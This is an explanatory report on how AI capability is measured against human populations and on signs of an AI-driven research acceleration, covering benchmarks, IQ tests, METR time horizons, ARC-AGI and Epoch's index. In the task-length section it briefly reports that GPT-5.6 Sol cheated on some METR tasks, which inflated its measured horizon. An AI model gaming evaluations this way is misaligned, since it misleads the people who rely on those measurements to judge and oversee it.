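The 15 percent requirement is uncertain too. It assumes a return to research of 1, but Chan and colleagues give a range of 1.2 to 1.9 for essentially the same quantity. Putting those values into the formula lowers the requirement to between 8 and 13 percent. At a return of 1.9, the 9 percent estimate would be just enough. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that AI is below the requirement.

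The gain per point also seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues judge that AI cannot yet set off an explosion but is probably getting closer. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues' work for that judgment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

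Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

These are remarkable changes, but research speeds up by less than AI's share of the work might suggest. If the 26 percent refers to working time and AI does that part instantly, the other 74 percent still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Even if AI did 80 percent of all the work instantly, research would be only five times as fast. The gain could be larger if staff used the time they saved to run experiments they would otherwise have skipped, and smaller if they had to spend it checking AI's work.

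AI systems do better than people on some direct tests of research ability and worse on others. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. AI systems also generally beat people at optimization problems, even when people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them. But AI systems do poorly on complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

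Forecasts vary accordingly. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert put the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029 at 20 percent, and the median skilled forecaster put it at 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported slightly shorter timelines in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the title of the group's November update as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

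### An explosion in some fields but not others

AI could improve faster and faster at AI research without doing so at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for its progress to accelerate. A lack of data could hold back the broad ones even while algorithms improved at an increasing rate.

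They think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. It would probably include software, games, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Chan and colleagues agree that AI might become superhuman in such fields long before it does so generally, and they expect progress in biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. This is close to Dearnaley's view, which makes an exception for checkable fields.

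Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could spread. An AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Either could quickly improve performance in fields with little data. Nobody knows how little data a very good learner would need, and this is the most important uncertainty in the limit claim.

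## Tests scored against human populations

The threshold is a percentile, so testing for it requires knowing how people do on the same tasks. Psychologists find this out by norming the test, which means giving it to a large sample chosen to represent some population and recording the distribution of scores. Any later score can then be converted to a percentile.

AI benchmarks usually offer a weaker comparison, a "human baseline", which is often just the average score of whichever people were available. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) mentions GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Experts in the relevant field average about 70 percent, and leading models have scored 85 to 88 percent. Those models beat the average expert, but the average doesn't show how many experts would beat the models.

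Many baselines have worse faults. Romero and colleagues cite a review that found small convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no estimate of uncertainty. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that some evaluations claim to measure human-like performance but have no human data. It also found that people often disagreed with the official answers to questions from common benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and how the test conditions differed from the model's.

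Small samples are especially unreliable at the 99th percentile. In a sample of 200 people, the top 1 percent is two people, so the cutoff depends almost entirely on who those two happen to be.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to collect a proper human norm. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same private tests as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. The score for each faculty would be the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

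Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample. That standard is much stricter than the threshold, which applies to the average across abilities. The plan has only hypothetical results so far. Burnell and colleagues say that much of attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition still lacks good tests, and that they are working with academics to build them.

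### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues try to get norms without testing anybody new. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect text-only questions with known human success rates. These come from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds; TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8; ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests; a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of adults aged 40 to 69; and ReliabilityBench, which 189 people in the United States and Britain took.
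2. Have a language model rate how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, from level 0 to level 5 or above, using a published rubric. The dimensions include several kinds of reasoning, five areas of knowledge, attention, and "volume", which reflects how long the task takes.
3. Give a language model the question, its success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and ask what percentage of the world's population would get it right.
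4. Convert that percentage into a difficulty level.

If a share $p$ of the world's population would succeed, the level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where $B$ is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that 1 person in 10 can do is at level 1, and a task that 1 in 1,000 can do is at level 3. One PISA question gives a formula linking the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute and asks how fast he walks. Only 19 percent of the students solved it, which would put it at level 0.7. If the language model estimated that 10 percent of all people could solve it, it would move to level 1.

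Level 2 corresponds to the 99th percentile of the world's population. Because that population includes small children, somewhat more than 1 percent of adults could do a level 2 task.

To check the extrapolation, Romero and colleagues asked five language models to predict a full sample's success rates from those of one group within it, such as women or the students of one country. On ICAR, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for assuming that the group's rate applied to everyone. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and the language models' adjustments made the ranking of questions by difficulty worse. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with an average of 0.83 for the unadjusted rates of individual countries.

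The errors also depended on the country. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural distance from the models' training data and to unfamiliar school curricula. A method for estimating the abilities of the whole world needs to work outside the English-speaking countries, where most people live.

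Nobody knows the true worldwide success rates, but the language models' estimates of them can't all be right. For TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the students' actual results by an average of 9 points, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore differ from those of each of the other models by an average of at least 34 points, so either DeepSeek or all four of the others must be off from the true worldwide rates by an average of at least 17 points.

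### What a level means

The original rubric assumed a base of 10 for every dimension, so that each extra level would make success ten times as rare. The estimated bases turned out to be very different:

| Dimension | Estimated base | How many times rarer success becomes over three levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 32 | About 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | About 5,100 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 300 |
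| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 130 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | About 5 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 2 |

Without this correction, rising three levels in knowledge would look like the same achievement as rising three in quantitative reasoning, although the share of people who succeed falls much more over three levels of knowledge. Romero and colleagues say that once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other dimensions. This is plausible for systems that learn from enormous amounts of text. But their paper has no table of AI systems' levels, so the finding doesn't show whether any system has reached the 99th percentile in any dimension, including knowledge.

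The bases are also rough. Each comes from a line through at most five points, one per level. For social cognition, the line slopes the wrong way, implying that people find harder questions easier, probably because there were so few questions at the higher levels. The data comes largely from school tests and short reasoning tests, and easy questions often greatly outnumber hard ones. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, which is the part that matters most when testing for the threshold.

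Romero and colleagues use language models to calibrate a scale for measuring language models. In reply to the objection that this is circular, they note that people could define a unit as the average length of a human foot and then use it to measure feet and other things. This is a good defense of using people to define the scale, but it doesn't address the possibility that the language models are wrong about people. If the models greatly overestimate how hard a type of question is for people, any AI that can answer it will seem more exceptional than it is. Two AI systems could still be compared on such a scale, since the error affects both, but a claim that an AI has passed 99 percent of humanity depends on the scale being accurate. Testing people in the countries where the estimates are poor would be the obvious way to check its accuracy.

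### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering a story, at the bottom. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

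The framework gives ten broad abilities 10 points each, and the total is the "AGI score":

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
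| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The test for long-term memory storage includes tasks such as summarizing the ending of a novel draft the user shared the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on these tasks. It also earned none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts, which count toward memory retrieval.

Even a score of 100 percent wouldn't show that a model had crossed the threshold. The test's standard is a well-educated adult, and the typical American graduate is only at about the 81st percentile if education tracks ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, so many graduates would presumably score lower. But the test has no human norms, so a score can't be converted to a percentile.

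The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't score higher there, even though it has disproved conjectures by Erdős. The framework is useful for finding abilities in which a model is worse than educated people, but it can't measure how far the model surpasses them in other abilities.

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models have probably gained some of the 3 points GPT-5 lost in on-the-spot reasoning, because those points were for working out hidden rules, and newer models are much better at such tests. Their memory scores are harder to guess, since they depend on whether external notes count. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a very long prompt to make up for missing long-term memory, or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall.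 DeepMind's approach, described by Burnell and colleagues, would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. A model that saves notes between sessions could therefore do much better at memory under that approach than under a strict reading of the AGI score.

### When one score is zero

GPT-5's total of 57 is the same as the ordinary average of its ten scores, expressed as percentages. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives a very different result:

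$$(90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30)^{1/10} = 0$$

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 percent, its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalized mean of $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

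$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and it is the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. The coherence-based score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1. On this score, GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent.

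Fourati gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16. It would be 0 with a true zero for memory, but the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid numerical problems. (It also uses an earlier set of scores with a total of 58.) The 16 is an artifact of that replacement, and a smaller number would bring it closer to 0. The final score is less sensitive to this choice, and the ten scores in the table give about 22 percent with a true zero for memory.

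Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5 scores 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to the measure's 24 percent than to GPT-5's ordinary average. This is weak evidence because a percentage on a puzzle test and a percentage of an educated adult's abilities are different units, and with a harder or easier set of puzzles the scores would not have been close.

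A better argument for penalizing imbalance is that many jobs depend on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model that scored 90 percent overall but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

But strict rules can also be unfair. A blind person might score zero for visual processing, which would make their geometric mean zero, an absurd measure of their general intelligence. How much a weakness matters depends on which tasks need the missing ability and whether there is another way to do them, so it can't be calculated from the ten scores alone.

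### IQ tests

IQ tests have norms that convert a score into a percentile of the human population, with the 99th percentile at about 135. The website TrackingAI regularly gives models two IQ tests, a public one from Mensa Norway and an unpublished one of its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 on the Mensa test, according to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*. About 1 person in 1,200 would score that high. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision) shared first place in April 2026 with 145.

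On the Mensa Norway test alone, several models have outscored 99 percent of people. But its questions are public, so models may have seen them and the answers in training. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3 scored 136 on that test in April 2025 but 116 on an unpublished one. The first score is higher than about 99 percent of people's and the second higher than about 86 percent's. Grok-4 Expert Mode had a smaller gap, with 136 and 126, according to AIgazine. Prior exposure to the questions is a likely reason for the gaps, although the unpublished test could also be harder or have a less accurate norm.

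Scores also depended heavily on whether models received the questions as text or as images. In Mr Branding's June 2025 list of TrackingAI results, o3 scored 133 on puzzles given as text and 86 on puzzles given as images. The top ten models in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) were all text-only. GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision)'s score of 145 suggests that the best models have since overcome their difficulty with images, at least on the public test.

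Keeping questions secret and improving models' vision would not solve a more basic problem, which is that a model's score may not predict how well it does other things. Psychologists use pattern puzzles because abilities correlate in people, so the scores help predict how someone will do at school and at work. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, argue that this link does not hold for AI. They say a person who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, but a model's result "measures only performance on the test itself".

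They are right that the link needs separate evidence for models, but they go too far in assuming that there is none. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, a model's score on one test helps predict how it will do on the rest.

### A general factor across models

Several studies have found this pattern by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then measuring how much of the variation in scores a single common factor explains. For people, the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent. A 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66 percent across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90 percent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. An earlier study of 29 models, described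 in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), instead found three related factors, the largest of which was comprehension.

The stronger factor in models does not show that they have more general intelligence than people. Krakauer points out that models are not a random sample from a population. Each company designs its new models to improve on the old ones, so later models do better at everything. If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, their scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing would similarly correlate strongly, mainly because older children are better at all three. Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies optimize them for the same well-known benchmarks.

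*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the single factor it found partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac think "achievement" is a better word than "intelligence" for what the models have, because the results resemble acquired knowledge and show little sign of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Their study predates most reasoning models, so that judgment may no longer hold.

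The common factor may have weakened since then. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. The drop would make sense if some models gained much more in mathematics than in general knowledge. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

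Even a strong factor can't reveal that every model lacks a particular ability. If all models score zero for long-term memory, there is no variation for the factor to explain, and the correlations among the other abilities stay as high as before. An IQ score of 145 is therefore no evidence that a model can remember a conversation from last week, although it would be for a person.

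## Benchmarks and task length as measures of general capability

Because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, researchers can rank models that never took the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with results from 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores under the formula

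$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one tested only on hard benchmarks end up on the same scale, as long as other models were tested on some of both. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never played each other.

Epoch set the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so no score corresponds to the 99th percentile of adults or to any other human percentile. A large sample of adults could take the same benchmarks to add people to the scale, but most would probably score very low because many of the benchmarks test programming or advanced mathematics.

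In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90 percent interval of 159 to 166. GPT-4 scored 126.2. Epoch later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. These scores are good evidence that Astra is more capable than GPT-4, but they don't measure how many people either model outperforms.

### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks come from three collections: short computer tasks, a broad range of software engineering, and machine learning research engineering.

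METR gets the human times by paying people to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. A person fails by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or reaching the eight-hour limit. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to emptysqua.re. METR then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

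$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent but only 70 minutes at 80 percent. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 5 minutes at 95 percent and 20 seconds at 99 percent. Those last two figures are only illustrative, because the curve is unreliable that far from its middle, but they show why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50 percent a low bar. People aren't perfectly reliable at these tasks either. METR's human times leave out everyone who failed, so it would be unfair to demand 99 percent from a model on the assumption that people achieve it.

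A horizon can't be converted to a percentile without more human data. METR would have to give the tasks to a representative sample of adults, work out a horizon for each person, and see how many were below the model's. On these tasks, current models would probably beat 99 percent of adults easily, because so few adults can program. How they would rank among professional programmers is much less clear. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample was very small and drawn from its staff's peers, which makes it a weak basis for comparison even with programmers.

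METR's tasks are also nearly too easy to measure the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to estimate the model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate and about 4 hours at 80 percent. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. As of October 6, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed no updates after May 8.

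The uncertainty was even greater for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. Counting them as failures is better for judging whether the model can complete tasks without cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly.

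### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI tests come closer to a direct comparison with ordinary people. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of colored grids changing according to a hidden rule, and has to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 people from a range of professions attempted candidate puzzles for at least $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 per puzzle solved. Together they attempted 1,848 different test items, so each person saw only a small part of the collection. This is a reasonable way to check that people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't provide the distribution of full-test scores needed to convert GPT-5's 10 to 18 percent into a percentile.

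ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that exactly 10 members of the public tried each game, and that only games easy enough for people entered the test. The score for a level depends on how few actions the AI needs to solve it, compared with the middle performer among the people who completed it. If 5 of the 10 people complete a level, the middle performer is third and did better than 7 of the 10 who tried, so the standard is a bit higher than an average person's performance.

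In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than that middle performer on 96 percent of levels. This shows that Astra is better at these games than a typical member of the public, but not that it is in the top 1 percent, because ten people are too few to establish that. Someone at the 90th percentile would beat all ten about 35 percent of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

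Astra achieved this with a harness that preserves its reasoning, the same one that produced its 99.9 percent score. The standard harness, which produced the 62.7 percent score, passes on only the notes that a model saves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the reasoning-preserving harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The highest score in that harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

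OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. That model's standard score was 7.8 percent, which many news reports, including one by TNW, compared with Astra's 99.9 percent. Under the same settings, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

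Astra's higher score seems more appropriate for a comparison with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. But the same principle would exclude a third setup, in which Astra could write and run code, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Astra used code to build maze solvers and other tools for particular games.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a model can do very well at them without being able to handle a project whose goals change halfway through.

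### Questions that hardly anyone can answer

Humanity's Last Exam contains about 2,500 questions written by specialists in a wide range of academic fields. Its makers chose questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Anthropic reports a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). No representative sample of people has taken the exam. A specialist could answer some questions in one field and would mostly have to guess at the rest, so a score of 10 percent might well beat 99 percent of adults.

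The same is true of FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra's 97.6 percent is far above the threshold for research-level mathematics, and a much lower score would have been too. Neither test provides much evidence about abilities that almost everyone has, such as remembering a conversation or noticing that a colleague is confused.

Astra's FrontierMath score also illustrates saturation, where the best models get so close to the maximum that a test can no longer measure improvement. If one model scores 97 percent and its successor 99, the successor could be slightly or vastly better. The remaining 3 percent may also include questions with faulty answers. thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that Epoch has begun to review popular benchmarks and found severe problems in some.

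A high score can also come from having seen the questions. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test, so it matters whether a score on any public exam was achieved "with tools".

Changing the details of a question is one way to detect memorization. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant facts to school mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and several models' scores fell sharply. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ignore such details, but the method is still useful for distinguishing memorized answers from the ability to solve the problem.

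Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on many tasks of the same type. Andrew Ng's *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes how a company that wants a model to use a web browser may build many simulated environments for practicing a narrow set of tasks. The model gains a real skill that benefits users. But psychologists can treat a few tests as a sample of a person's abilities partly because most people haven't spent months practicing for those tests. If a model has, its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks for which nobody built a practice environment. The best check is a test whose format is new to both the developers and the model.

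### Paid work

Tests of professional work avoid some of these problems by using assignments that someone would pay for. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote its tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Yale Review quotes OpenAI as saying in 2025 that the leading models were "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts".

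Winning half of such comparisons would put a model level with a typical professional. The win rate for a top professional is harder to guess, because even the best people sometimes produce worse work than an average colleague. Suppose the quality of one person's work varies from task to task as much as average quality varies between professionals. Someone at the 99th percentile would then win about 91 percent of comparisons with randomly chosen colleagues. A model would need a similar win rate to match that rank.

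GDPval's assignments come with everything the model needs, whereas much of the difficulty in a real job is working out what someone wants. This limitation doesn't apply to the data two AI companies have published on how their own staff use AI agents. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's results gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

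Naam's comparison is persuasive evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to real work, but its exact ratios are uncertain. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR's times come from people new to each task, and he notes that an expert in the relevant area might be up to 10 times as fast, which alone could account for a large part of the gap. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents became much more useful.

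### Direct contests with people

In a direct contest, people and models face the same task under the same rules, and everyone can see who took part. Forecasting tournaments are a particularly good example because the answers can't have leaked, since nobody knows them when the contestants submit their forecasts.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. A model's rank in a forecasting tournament gives its percentile only among people who enter such tournaments, who are probably much better at forecasting than most people. Luck also matters when there are few questions. A company that entered 20 versions of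 its model and reported only the best would have an unfair advantage.

A persuasion contest can randomly assign strangers to talk with either a model or a person, then compare how much their opinions changed or how much they donated to a charity. The result depends on the human persuaders, because professional fundraisers are much harder to beat than randomly chosen adults. It also depends on the medium, since a model that can produce a dozen relevant facts in seconds has an advantage in a text chat that it might not have in person. Winning such a contest would be strong evidence of persuasive ability, and wins in enough unrelated contests would gradually add up to evidence of general ability.

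METR has run a contest that also controls for cost. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1 percent of speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while two older models made no gains that held up.

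METR calls the budget at which people and AI get equal results the "expenditure horizon". Its estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, so the best models achieved more on small budgets and people achieved more on large ones. METR based its figure for the human cost on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and considers it very uncertain. But this kind of measurement shows how much a model can achieve with the same resources as a person, which benchmark scores usually don't.

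### A high level and a rising rate

The measures so far would not by themselves reveal an intelligence explosion, because they describe a level of ability rather than how fast ability is improving.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to measuring the rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by about 6 points a year for models without special training in reasoning, and by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. It had earlier dated the change to April 2024 and estimated the speed-up at 90 percent. Since the speed-up, the best public models' scores have stayed close to a straight line. Astra's score of 167 was well within the margin of error of the 165 expected from that trend for early September 2026.

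A straight line on this index can still mean very rapid progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a model's time horizon at 80 percent success doubles with every 5 points. At 14 points a year, horizons would double 2.8 times, becoming about seven times as long each year. An explosion would appear on the index only as a line that kept getting steeper. A single good invention would produce one increase in slope followed by another straight stretch, which is the pattern seen in 2024.

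METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides evidence of a new increase. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. On the company's own version of the index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

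Epoch's public table shows something similar. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year up to June 2026. Some of that was catching up, as Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and slightly ahead of all other developers' models by June 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

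But the public data may miss part of the acceleration. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times before METR included more recent internal models. If companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves, the public trend line could stay straight while progress inside the companies accelerates. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

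The rate warrants caution for other reasons too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI also says that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A sharp acceleration confined to mathematics and programming could therefore look general on the index. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted.

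The index is also slow to show a change in the rate of progress. Epoch's 90 percent prediction interval extends about 5.5 points above the trend in September 2026 and slowly widens. If the rate suddenly doubled to 28 points a year, it would take around six months for a typical new leading model to rise above that interval. Saturation could hide an acceleration for longer, since a model can't score above 100 percent on any of the benchmarks. Unless harder benchmarks are added, the index could level off even during an explosion in capability.

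### Readings that would show the threshold

The threshold requires a percentile, and none of the established measures provides one for general ability:

| Measure | People in the comparison | A recent result | What a percentile of adults would require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | Adults' scores on the same benchmarks |
| Time horizon | Skilled programmers who succeeded | At least 16 hours at 50 percent, about 4 hours at 80 percent (Claude Mythos Preview) | A horizon for each person in a large sample |
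| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten members of the public per game | 62.7 or 99.9 percent (GPT-6 Astra) | Many more players per game |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No general sample | 74.2 percent with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) | Adults' scores, which would probably be very low |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No general sample | 97.6 percent (GPT-6 Astra) | Adults' scores, which would nearly all be zero |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | "Approaching" experts in 2025 | A link between professionals' results and those of all adults |

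Success on many benchmarks doesn't establish general capability, because the tests overlap heavily in what they measure. Many of them cover mathematics, programming and puzzles with definite answers, but hardly any test learning over several weeks.

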